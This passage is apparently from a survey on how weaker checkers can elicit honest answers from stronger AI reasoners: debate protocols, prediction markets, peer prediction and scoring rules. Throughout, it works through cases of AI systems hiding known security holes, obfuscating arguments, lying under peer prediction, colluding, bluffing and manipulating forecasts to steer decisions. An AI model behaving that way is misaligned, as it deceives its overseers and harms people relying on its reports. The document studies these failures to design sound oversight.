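Factoring is a simplified example. Fast tests can show that a large number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose the number is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, splits the numbers from 2 up to its square root into two ranges, and asserts that neither contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these assertions is false but not which one. If she could always tell, she could find the factor by repeatedly halving the range, which would take only about 1,000 steps for a number with 2,048 binary digits. But nobody knows a practical way to factor such numbers.

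Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat a debate, since a judge could learn to recognise arguments of this type. They worry more about their general recipe, in which the dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. She argues for the claim, argues that it supports her answer, and then repeats the process on the claim itself. Eventually she is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to prove anything.

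An honest argument can look the same to the judge. In one of Barnes and Christiano's examples, less than half of the honest argument had been written out, but it already had about 30 steps, and an error in almost any of them could have been fatal. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking 20 at random finds the error only 2% of the time. A dishonest critic can truthfully say that she can't rule out a flaw in a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could justify trusting an argument only if it was small enough to search, or robust enough to survive a few errors.

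In a market, a trader can therefore know the conclusion is false and still have no profitable bet against any single step. She can sell shares in the conclusion itself, but she gets paid only if someone can settle it without finding the faulty step.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by letting the critic state probabilities instead of naming the flaw. Their protocol has a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob. It fixes a number ρ in advance and runs as follows.

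1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws "yes" or "no" at random with Bob's probability and pays Alice a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over the truth of the subclaims. The protocol draws a set of answers from it and works out whether the current claim would then be true.
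4. If Bob's new probabilities disagree with his old one in the direction Alice named, she gains on average in proportion to the gap, and Bob loses the same amount. If she named the wrong direction, she pays him.
5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the process repeats from the second step. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round.
6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

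Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Alice has to pick one to pursue and will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to 0.01. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she gains very little. In the older form of debate, Bob would have had to guess which subclaim was false.

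In general, Bob defends himself by giving probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, in nearly the sense Dwork and colleagues use. Here, the same indistinguishability that lets a silent reasoner go undetected in a market protects a critic who really doesn't know where the flaw is.

### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds for arguments that are d levels deep. If Alice is honest and her argument meets the conditions described below, her expected payoff on almost every question is at least

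1/ρ^(d+1),

however Bob plays. And for any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who holds her expected payoff to at most

Pr(Alice's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that shrinks as Bob gets more computing power. Lying therefore lowers what Alice can expect to earn. It follows that if Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then responds as well as he can, her best strategies give the correct answer with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is the tolerated error and η is set to ε/ρ^(d+1).

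An honest Alice needs an argument in which she can answer every subclaim correctly. The argument must also be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·ε. The paper's July 2026 revision corrects a mistake in the main theorem caused by an earlier version's definition of stability.

Bob can beat Alice when she lies, even if her argument is unstable or its subclaims are too hard for anyone. The protocol errs on the side of rejecting arguments, including some correct ones.

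Bob needs more computation than the paper's word "comparable" might suggest. The number of times he must call Alice's program is proportional to q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the question. With ρ = 4, five levels and ε = 1%, the factor 1/η² alone is about 1.7 × 10¹¹. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and doesn't show that training would find him. It builds him by a procedure that nobody can run in practice, since each step compares his probabilities with the true answers.

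In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train such a pair using two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model. The models answered questions about long passages, and stronger models judged the final claims. Training did not produce truthful reasoning, which Guan and Hou attribute to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the behaviour that gradient-based training finds. An experiment with one very small model is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. They also trained the estimator to match the judges' verdicts instead of the game's payoffs, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability.

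### Arguments that can survive a few errors

Whether the protocol can accept an honest argument depends on the argument's stability. For example, an argument might claim that a majority of 99 published studies support some drug. If 66 of them do, 17 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. A random choice of 17 of the 66 includes any particular study about a quarter of the time, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 studies support the drug, a single error is enough, and ρ is 50. If the conclusion requires all 99 to be right, ρ is 99. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal from the judge's verdicts is proportional to ρ^d.

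| What the conclusion needs | ρ | ρ^d for five levels |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99, when 66 are true | about 4 | about 1,000 |
| A majority of 99, when 50 are true | 50 | about 310 million |
| All 99 to be true | 99 | about 9.5 billion |

The last figure is also the number of claims in the entire argument, so the protocol saves nothing there.

Barnes, commenting on a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, praised the mathematics but didn't think it solved the original problem. She thought the difficulty had always been to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and that a protocol could avoid being fooled simply by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She would like a protocol that could recognise when the debaters understand an argument well enough to spot any flaw in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply in the paper that people should be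 suspicious anyway of conclusions that depend delicately on many imprecise judgements.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob can either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses, or choose a subclaim at random to pursue. If Alice says that two thirds of the studies support the drug when in fact no majority does, at least a quarter of those she counted as supportive must be false. Bob therefore has at least a 25% chance of picking a false one, even if he doesn't know where the errors are. Over five levels, his chance of reaching a false claim that the judge can recognise is at least 1 in 1,024, and about 4,700 repetitions give him a 99% chance of reaching one at least once.

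In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. This guarantee holds for every individual question, while the guarantee for prover-estimator debate against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning it can put questions to the judge but has no information about how the answers relate to one another. In that case, finding the flaw takes a number of questions proportional to ρ^d.

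The digit of π is an extreme case because every step of its calculation has to be right. Repeatedly splitting the calculation in half gives q = 2 and ρ = 2, so a calculation of 2⁴⁰ steps needs on the order of 2⁴⁰ questions. A referee who has the program can avoid this by checking any step mechanically. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for machine-checked proofs of mathematical claims and keeping debate for claims that rest on evidence. The problem remains for long chains of human judgements in which every step matters. A stronger reasoner may be right but have only such a chain as its argument, and a checker using either protocol would have to reject its answer.

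## Settling bets when the truth cannot be checked

In logical induction, the deductive process settles the bets. It is completely reliable because it outputs only sentences that follow from the axioms, and eventually outputs all of them. Most questions that a checker would ask a stronger reasoner have no equally reliable source of answers.

### What a reliable source does for the market

If the deductive process released a sentence and later its negation, no plausible worlds would remain in which to value a trader's shares, because no propositionally consistent world makes both true. The trader's plausible gains would come only from the finitely many days before the contradiction, so they would be bounded. No trader could then exploit the market, and any prices would satisfy the criterion.

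A source can also be wrong without contradicting itself. Suppose a human inspector takes the place of the deductive process and labels software functions as safe or unsafe. He labels every function that uses a certain library as safe, although some of them have security holes. Traders would learn this pattern and push the price of "safe" toward $1 for all of those functions. A trader who knew which functions had holes would lose every bet that they were unsafe.

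Hobson (2023), in *What happens with logical induction when*, asked whether traders with unlimited money could replace the deductive process. One such trader might push the price of φ towards 1 minus the price of ¬φ, with permission to lose up to n dollars by day n. Mark Xu tentatively replied that this would more or less work, although the continuity requirement would call for a family of such traders. If the traders' axioms contradicted each other, there might be no price at which they stopped trading, or their orders might cancel at every price, in which case any price would do. Neither Hobson nor Xu proved anything, but the idea is a useful way to think about settlement. The deductive process acts like a trader that can never go bankrupt, so all the others eventually have to accept its prices.

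A reliable source may also cover only some of the claims. Suppose an AI company publishes several hundred mathematics manuscripts written by one of its models. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. The others have only informal proofs, which could contain errors.

The Lean checker can settle bets on the formalised results, provided somebody confirms that each formal statement means what the manuscript claims. The rest would need market prices, and the market would need another way to settle bets. It could sell shares that pay $1 if anyone formalises the result by 2030. But a trader who thinks a theorem is 90% likely to be true, and that a true theorem of this kind has a 30% chance of being formalised in time, would value a share at only 27 cents. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, point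 out that real markets on such questions often end up predicting whether someone will prove a claim rather than whether it is true.

### Checking a random sample

A sponsor could instead pay experts to check a random sample of the unformalised results. Suppose the sponsor checks each claim with probability a. If S(r) is the payment that a proper scoring rule gives for the report r, the sponsor pays S(r)/a when it checks the claim and nothing otherwise. The expected payment is

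a·S(r)/a + (1 − a)·0 = S(r),

the same as if the sponsor checked everything. A risk-neutral reasoner therefore still does best by reporting its actual probability, as long as it can't predict or influence which claims the sponsor will check.

This would help with the AI system described earlier, which knows which ten of a program's 1,000 functions have security holes but gives every function a 1% probability of having one. Under the logarithmic rule with b = $1, its total score is 10·ln(0.01) + 990·ln(0.99) ≈ −$56. If it gave the ten functions 99% and the others 0.1%, its score would be about −$1, so hiding what it knows costs it about $55. If the sponsor has a slow but reliable test, applies it to one function in twenty and multiplies the payments by 20, hiding still costs $55 on average, but the amount is much less predictable. The sample has a 60% chance of containing none of the ten functions,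 and each one it does contain costs the system about $92 more.

The sample has to come from the claims that still need settling. In the mathematics example, manuscripts that already have Lean proofs would be a poor sample, because an error in a manuscript may be the reason it has no Lean proof. The experts also have to finish the hard checks. If they replace difficult manuscripts with easier ones, a reasoner can learn which of its claims are unlikely to be checked.

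Some claims may be impossible to check at any price. If the reasoner knows that a claim is one of these, its expected payment is zero whatever it reports, so the scoring rule gives it no reason to be honest. If there is a small chance of a check, honesty still maximizes the expected payment, but only by a small amount. Suppose b = $100 and the reasoner is 90% sure that a function has a hole. Reporting 1% lowers its expected payment by about $382 if the chance of a check is what the sponsor assumed. If the true chance is 500 times smaller, the lie lowers the expected payment by only 76 cents, and any outside benefit worth a dollar would outweigh that.

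An AI system trained on sampled checks might learn to report honestly everywhere, or only where a check seems possible. Both habits earn the same reward on every claim the sponsor checks, so those checks can't show which one the system has learned. The sponsor can test for the difference by including claims that look uncheckable but whose answers it secretly knows. Applying the results to claims that really are uncheckable requires assuming that the system treats both kinds the same way.

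### Playing a claim as a game

The logical form of a claim can also prevent settlement. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the example of "Bob will die", which is verifiable because, if it is true, we will eventually find out. A share in it pays $1 when he dies. "Bob is immortal" is falsifiable, and a share in it can pay $1 immediately, provided the holder returns it if Bob dies.

Claims that combine "there is" and "for every" may be neither verifiable nor falsifiable. An example is the claim that a drug's success rate would approach 60% in ever larger trials. It means that for every margin of error there is a number of patients after which the rate always stays within that margin of 60%, which no finite trial can prove or refute.

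Settling such claims on day t by checking only the numbers up to t doesn't work. For example, the claim that some number x is at least as large as every number y is false, but it would pass this check every day, because x = t is the largest of the numbers up to t. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that for claims with four alternating quantifiers ("for every… there is… for every… there is…"), no program can compute payouts that approach $1 for every true claim and $0 for every false one.

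Their alternative adapts a game by the logician Jaakko Hintikka. A player called the Verifier names a finite set of candidates when the claim begins with "there is a number", and an opponent called the Falsifier names a finite set of challenges when it begins with "for every number". Once they have dealt with every quantifier, the statement that remains can be checked at a known time. A share in the claim is the right to play as the Verifier, who wins $1 if that statement is true.

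In the example of the largest number, the Verifier might name 1,000 and 1,000,000. The Falsifier answers 1,000,001 and wins, so the share is worthless. If the claim is instead that for every y there is an x at least as large, the Falsifier has to go first. The Verifier can always name the same number, so the share is worth $1.

In the full market, polynomial-time programs trade these shares and play the games. The price setter plays against those who bet on a claim by copying the strategies of those who bet on its negation, so it wins exactly as many games as it loses. No program can exploit the resulting prices, and the price of every claim converges. The limit is $1 if some program can win as the Verifier against every program that might play the Falsifier, and $0 if some program can always win as the Falsifier.

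But a claim can be true even if no program can win it. For example, for every program there is a number of steps after which, if it hasn't stopped, it never will. If the program stops, the step at which it stops is such a number; otherwise, any number works. To win, the Verifier would have to compute such a number for whichever program the Falsifier named. It could then determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. The Falsifier has no sure way to win either, since some Verifier will happen to name a large enough number. The convergence theorem therefore doesn't determine the claim's price, although a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic, which can prove the claim, would eventually price it at $1.

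The theorem's least realistic assumption is that the market includes every possible player. A claim that a program is secure means that no input breaks it, so the Falsifier can win only by naming one that does. If the AI system that wrote the program is the only player able to name such an input, it can play the Verifier for a false claim and collect the dollar every time. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also warn that when one side is more expensive to play, the price will partly reflect that expense.

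### Paying by the last report

For some questions, such as whether a past policy caused a recession, no decisive observation may ever arrive. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, settle these bets using the participants' own reports. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports and give a probability. After each report, the market ends with some fixed probability. The last k participants receive a flat fee, and everyone else receives

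b·Σ rᵢ·ln(qᵢ/q′ᵢ),

where q is the participant's report, q′ is the one before it and r is the last report in the market. This is the logarithmic market scoring rule with the last report in place of the outcome.

Paying people simply for agreeing with the next participant would not produce honest reports. The payment is higher when two people agree on something nearly certain than when they agree on something doubtful, so a participant would gain by exaggerating and pulling the next person along. If the next person couldn't see the report, the participant would gain by moving towards what everyone believed at the start. Srinivasan and colleagues show that both temptations fade when the last participant has enough additional information. If k later participants each have a private piece of evidence, or signal, a participant's expectation of the last report differs from her own belief by at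 most

¼·((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η))·(1 − δ)^k.

Here η is the smallest probability that any signal has under either answer, and δ measures how informative the least informative participant is. For example, suppose each participant's signal points to the right answer 70% of the time. Then η is 0.3 and δ is about 0.083, so 45 later participants bring the difference below one percentage point. Only six are needed to make honesty strictly optimal, because with two possible signals any lie has to be a big one. To get 100 participants on average, with six paid the flat fee, the sponsor would give the market a 1% chance of ending after each report.

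Under these conditions, honest reporting is an equilibrium, which means that nobody can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. In one of the other equilibria, everybody repeats the same number whatever they believe. Nobody then improves on the previous report, so the scored participants earn nothing.

The result assumes that participants are rational and risk-neutral, start from the same prior probabilities, and know all this about each other. It also assumes that their signals are independent once the true answer is fixed. This last assumption is a poor fit for AI systems that learned from the same data, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

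Suppose everyone has read the same flawed review of a program and is 90% sure that it is secure, but it isn't. The sponsor opens the market at 50%, with b = $100. The first participant reports 90%, everyone else repeats it, and the market ends there. The first participant receives

100·(0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5)) ≈ $36.8.

If somebody had settled the bet by the truth, she would have lost $160.9.

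Suppose a later participant has found a security hole and reports 10%. The next one can't follow her argument and moves the probability back to 90%, where it stays until the end. She loses 100·0.8·ln(9) ≈ $175.8, and he gains the same amount. If the bets were settled by the truth, she would have gained $219.7. If she expects the others to ignore her, she does best to report 90% herself.

Srinivasan and colleagues' theorem rules out this behaviour by assuming that later participants recognise and use her information. A checker can't rely on that assumption when one reasoner knows something the others can't evaluate.

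*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey, calls "self-resolving prediction market" a misnomer because the mechanism is really a sequence of peer comparisons. It is sceptical of ordinary markets that settle on their own final prices, which it compares to bubbles. It describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which was right about 75% of the outcomes. The replications took so long that the researchers eventually paid out on the final prices. But the traders had expected the replications to settle their bets, so the market's accuracy is no evidence that settling on final prices works.

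### Settling by submitted evidence

Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, ask traders for evidence as well as probabilities. Their main example is a market on which of several language models is best at some task. A piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and it supports every model that answers correctly. The market closes once it has K pieces of evidence. If θᵢ is the fraction that supports model i, the market draws the winner at random, choosing model i with probability

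exp(θᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(θⱼ/τ).

This formula is called a softmax, and τ is its temperature. At low temperatures the model with the most support is almost always drawn, while at high temperatures every model has a nearly equal chance.

To reward evidence, Hossain and colleagues change the constant b in the logarithmic market scoring rule. They replace it with β(R), a positive number that falls as R, the total quality of the evidence so far, rises. If model ω wins, a trader who changes the probabilities from q′ to q and the quality from R′ to R receives

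β(R)·ln(q_ω) − β(R′)·ln(q′_ω).

Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so lowering β raises the payment even if the trader doesn't change the probabilities. If two models are at 50% each and a trader's evidence lowers β from $100 to $95, she earns 5·ln(2) ≈ $3.47 whichever model wins. If the market is already at 90% to 10%, she earns $1.63 on average for the same evidence. Traders therefore earn the most for evidence when the market is most uncertain. With n models, the sponsor can lose at most ln(n) times the starting value of β.

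When an outside event settles the market, traders do strictly best by submitting all their evidence and reporting honestly. When the evidence itself settles the market, however, this strategy is only approximately optimal, because a trader can influence the result by withholding some evidence. Hossain and colleagues prove that for any amount ε, there is a temperature at which no trader can gain more than ε by withholding evidence.

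The required temperature can be very high. Suppose model A answers 80% of the questions correctly, model B answers 60% correctly, and one trader holds 5% of the evidence.

| Temperature | Chance that A wins | Most the trader can shift this chance by withholding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88.1% | 25 points |
| 1 | 55.0% | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 51.0% | 0.5 points |
| 21 | 50.2% | 0.1 points |

If β starts at $100, the proof requires a temperature of about 21 to keep the trader's possible gain below $1. This is a worst-case bound, and a lower temperature may be enough in practice. But at 21 the market settles almost by coin toss, so an honest price gives almost no information about which model is better. Hossain and colleagues reply that the sponsor can ignore the draw and study the evidence, which traders still have reason to submit because the payment for evidence doesn't shrink as the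 temperature rises.

The result then depends on the quality of the evidence. The theorems cover traders who withhold evidence but not those who make it up. Other traders can't be trusted to vet it, since they would approve whatever supported their own bets. Hossain and colleagues therefore have a language model decide whether each item is relevant, correct and new. Anyone may stake money to challenge a decision. The model then reads their argument, and they lose the stake if it doesn't change its decision. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the model remains a central point of failure. A checker who worries that a stronger reasoner could mislead its judge would have the same worry about this model.

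Counting evidence also suits only some questions, such as comparing two models, which is the kind Hossain and colleagues have in mind. It doesn't work for checking a proof, because a proof with 999 sound steps and one false one fails even though 99.9% of the evidence supports it.

### Paying for answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction, which economists developed for settings such as crowdsourcing, pays for an answer according to how well it helps predict other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without seeing any other answer and then after seeing a second participant's. The second participant scores

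ln Pr(first answer | second answer) − ln Pr(first answer).

The procedure repeats this for every pair and adds up the scores. The expert can be weak because it only has to predict answers, not judge whether they are right.

If all the models share the same prior probabilities, honest answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected payoff. Qiu and colleagues extend the result to models with different priors, where honesty is approximately optimal if there are enough participants and experts. With four possible answers and moderate disagreement (the two constants that measure how much the probabilities vary add up to 2), keeping the gain from dishonesty below 0.1 with 95% confidence requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts.

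The experiments used far fewer. In the main one, four copies of an 8-billion-parameter language model answered questions from a set of about 37,000 in 85 subjects, and one copy was told to deceive. The only expert was a 135-million-parameter model. Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

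A second set of experiments tested how well peer prediction scores and a judge's scores distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times larger than the judge, the judge's scores were worse than random guessing. Peer prediction scores became more reliable as the size gap between the participants and the expert grew, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger.

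These results are encouraging for a checker that is much weaker than the systems it questions. But the deceptive models lied because their prompts told them to, and in the training experiment honest copies outnumbered them three to one. Lies are easy to detect when most other answers are honest and often right. The experiments didn't test what happens when the honest answers are wrong.

The mechanism can reward participants for a shared error and penalise the only one who is right. In the example of the insecure program that everyone believes is secure, suppose the expert initially gives a 50% chance that any participant will answer "secure", and raises it to 90% after seeing another participant say so. Each mistaken participant then scores ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59 for each of the others. If one participant knows about the hole and answers "insecure", the expert gives a 90% chance that each of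 the others will say "insecure" too. They all say "secure", so she scores ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ −1.61 for each of them.

Qiu and colleagues give a reason to hope that this won't always happen. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so a correct answer may help the expert predict the others' mistakes. If the answer describes a security hole that most reviewers overlook, the expert might raise its probability that the others will say "secure" to 95%. The participant who is right would then score ln(0.95/0.5) ≈ 0.64, more than the mistaken ones. But this only works if the expert understands which mistakes are common, and a very weak expert may not.

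The theorems also assume that participants don't coordinate. Suppose they agree to answer "secure" whenever the program's name has an even number of letters, and the expert doesn't know about the agreement. Their answers always match, so each scores 0.59 every time. Honest participants whose answers match 90% of the time would average 0.37. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

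## Traders that pursue their own ends

The traders in logical induction are programs on a list, and none has goals of its own. Some bet sensibly, some bet at random, and some happen to bet as a manipulator would. To show that the market will correct an error, Garrabrant and colleagues need only identify a program on the list that would profit from the error, because the program doesn't have to be persuaded to bet.

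When a checker sets up a market to elicit beliefs, the traders are people or AI systems that choose what to report, and there may be only a few of them. If the one trader who knows about a security hole expects to do better by keeping quiet or lying, the price stays wrong. This can happen even if someone settles every bet correctly.

### Bluffing

Hanson's market scoring rule makes honesty the best choice only for someone who trades once. A trader who can trade again may bluff, betting against her own information to mislead others and then profiting from their mistakes. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) works out when bluffing is profitable.

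In one of their examples, Alice and Bob each see one coin and trade in a market on whether both landed heads. Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again. With fair coins, the price starts at 25%. Let b = $100, and suppose Alice sees tails, so she knows the answer is no. If she truthfully moves the price to zero, she earns 100·ln(1/0.75) ≈ $28.8. If she bluffs by raising it to 50%, as she would with heads, she loses about $40.5 on that trade. Half the time, Bob has heads. If he then believes her and raises the price to 99%, she earns $460.5 by moving it back to zero. The bluff therefore earns her about $190 on average.

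A rational Bob would expect Alice to bluff. Chen and colleagues find an equilibrium for the case where Alice's first trade must be either truthful or the bet she would make with heads. With fair coins, she bluffs a third of the time when she has tails, and Bob raises the price only to 75% when he has heads. Bluffing then earns her $28.8 on average, the same as trading truthfully. Her last trade corrects the price, but a checker who reads the price before that trade may see 75% for something Alice knows is false.

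Bluffing is profitable here because the two coins are independent, so neither trader can infer anything about the other's coin from their own. Chen and colleagues contrast this with customers betting on whether a batch of products contains good materials. A product breaks in its first month 1% of the time if the materials are good and 10% of the time if they are poor, and each customer knows only whether their own product broke. The customers' information overlaps, so anyone who waits lets others take the profit first, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to bet truthfully. Reviewers who have each run a similar test on a program are like these customers. But if an attack needs a fault in both halves of the program, and each reviewer has inspected one half, they are like the coin traders and can profit from bluffing.

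One remedy is to pay less for later trades. If Alice's last trade paid only half as much, she would, by the same calculation, bluff one time in 15 instead of one in three. Chen and colleagues prove that discounting later trades makes prices approach the fully informed price exponentially fast, even if trading never ends. Without discounting, no equilibrium of the endless market reveals everything in a finite number of trades when the traders' information is independent, as with the coins.

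A developer who trains AI traders can also reward each trade in isolation, relying on what *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) calls the market's "one-step" truthfulness. If training counts only the money from Alice's first trade, she loses $40.5 by bluffing and earns $28.8 by being honest. But this makes the trader honest only if it cares about nothing beyond the reward for its current trade, and the developer can't directly choose what the trained system ends up caring about.

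### Forecasts that change the outcome

Proper scoring rules assume that the forecaster can't influence the event. People who read a market price may act on it, so the assumption can fail.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, write f(p) for the probability that the event has once the forecaster has reported p. A report is honest if f(p) = p, which makes it a fixed point of f. In their example, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

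f(p) = p − 1.5·(p − 0.1)·(p − 0.6)·(p − 0.9).

There are three honest forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the logarithmic rule, however, the forecaster does best by reporting about 97%, which makes the probability of a run 94%. Its expected score is then −0.25, compared with −0.33 for an honest report of 10%. Proper scoring rules give accurate forecasters higher expected scores when the outcome is more certain, so a forecaster with influence gains by making the outcome more predictable. In this example, the forecaster would help cause a bank run and exaggerate the danger.

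Weak influence can also distort reports. The quadratic scoring rule, another proper rule, pays 2pᵢ − Σ pⱼ² when outcome i occurs. Suppose an event has an 80% probability if the forecaster reports 80%, and each percentage point added to the report raises that probability by 0.2 percentage points. The forecaster then gets the highest expected score by reporting 90%, even though that report makes the true probability only 82%. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen influences, Oesterheld and colleagues found an average distance of 0.10 between the best report and the true probabilities.

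For two outcomes, some scoring rule provably makes the error in a forecaster's report as small as one likes, provided the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But such rules penalize some mistakes far more than others. Suppose each extra point in the report can add up to half a point to the true probability. To keep the error below one point, an exponential rule of the kind used in the proof penalizes a small mistake near 2/3 about 4,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but its model deals with yes-or-no questions and includes audits.

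Another remedy is to use a market in which each trader has little weight. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the equilibrium price is then close to a fixed point, because no trader can move the price far enough to profit from changing the outcome. In the bank example, the price could still settle near 90% when 10% would have been equally accurate and much better for the bank.

### Forecasts that guide a decision

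*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% would trigger the care and so prove wrong. The forecaster gets its best score by predicting exactly 70%, so these patients receive no extra care and 90% of them die.

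The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, but it can test only the forecast for the option it chooses. Under the logarithmic rule, an accurate forecast scores −0.33 on average for patients without extra care and −0.50 for patients with it, because outcomes without extra care are more predictable. The forecaster therefore gains by claiming that 95% would die with extra care, since the hospital then withholds the care and can't test the claim.

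Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule for a single forecaster avoids this problem if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to specify how good each one is. The decision maker can restore the forecaster's incentive to be honest by choosing at random, giving every option some chance, but then it must sometimes take an option it believes is terrible.

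Hudson's solution is to have two or more forecasters compete. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so the amounts they receive add up to zero. The decision maker judges each option by its most favourable forecast and takes the one that looks best. Suppose both forecasters in the hospital example claim that 95% of treated patients would die. The hospital withholds the care, and each forecaster receives zero. If one switches to the true figure of 20%, the hospital gives the care. The honest forecaster gains −0.50 − (−2.41) = 1.91 on average, and the other loses the same amount. A forecaster no longer gains by steering the hospital towards predictable patients, because doing so raises both scores equally.

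Hudson proves that honest forecasts are an equilibrium under this scheme, and that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the option it would prefer if it knew the truth. No other kind of symmetric rule guarantees this. Forecasts for options not taken may still be somewhat wrong, but a rival can profit from a large enough error.

The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which is a serious limitation when one of them is a stronger reasoner. Suppose Alice knows that 20% of patients die with extra care and 90% die without it, but Bob wrongly believes that 20% die either way. The hospital averages their forecasts, which Hudson's theory also allows when there are two forecasters. If both report sincerely, the averages are 20% with care and 55% without, so the hospital gives the care and each forecaster scores zero. If Alice instead claims that 95% die with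 care, that average rises to 57.5% and the hospital withholds it. Her accurate forecast of 90% for patients without extra care then beats Bob's by 1.15 on average. She gains by getting the hospital to choose the option whose death rate she knows better than Bob does.

Hudson tested the scheme in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker favoured actions with better predicted results. Ordinary training, which rewarded the model for influencing the choice, made its forecasts more accurate for the chosen action but less accurate across all actions, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. Under the competitive objective, both the forecasts and the decisions kept improving. The competitive objective also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. One version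 trained two slightly different forecasts from the same model against each other, and this worked faster than removing the incentive to manipulate. The incentive worked in training, but the environment was far simpler than any real decision.

### An auction of promises

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) avoid asking about options that nobody takes. Each round, their agent chooses an option and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Programs called hypotheses each recommend an option and promise a reward. They bid in an auction, and none can bid more than its wealth. The agent takes the option the highest bidder recommends and uses the promised reward as its estimate. The winning hypothesis pays what it promised and collects the actual reward.

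In the hospital example, let the reward be 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. A hypothesis that promises 0.8 for extra care breaks even on average. A rival that recommends withholding the care can win only by promising more than 0.8 for untreated patients, not by disparaging the treatment. Only a tenth of untreated patients survive, so the rival loses at least 0.7 on average each time it wins.

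An agent must satisfy two conditions to count as boundedly rational in this theory:

- Its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested its recommendations, and the total of the rewards minus the promises in those tests must fall without limit.

Such agents eventually earn, on average, at least what any efficiently recognisable option guarantees. If distant binary digits of π are unpredictable, the agents learn to prefer a sure 60 cents to a bet that pays $1 when such a digit is 1. As in logical induction, these results hold only in the long run.

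The theory also relies on hypotheses being programs. Suppose a strategic bidder knows that extra care saves 80% of patients, and the only rival bid is 0.1. It can promise 0.11 and keep the remaining 0.69. The hospital makes the right choice but estimates an 11% chance of survival. In the formal theory, another program on the list would outbid it by promising 0.79, but a handful of strategic bidders may not include one that would do this.

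Testing hypotheses can also cause harm. The agent gives every hypothesis a small allowance so that none is permanently shut out of bidding. In one of the paper's examples, hypothesis i receives 1/(n·i²) in round n, so the first hypothesis on the list gets about 14.4 over a million rounds. If it keeps recommending no extra care and promising 0.9, it can win roughly 20 of those rounds, and in each one a patient goes without the care. Even rare tests are too risky for decisions where one mistake would be catastrophic.

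### Copies that act alike

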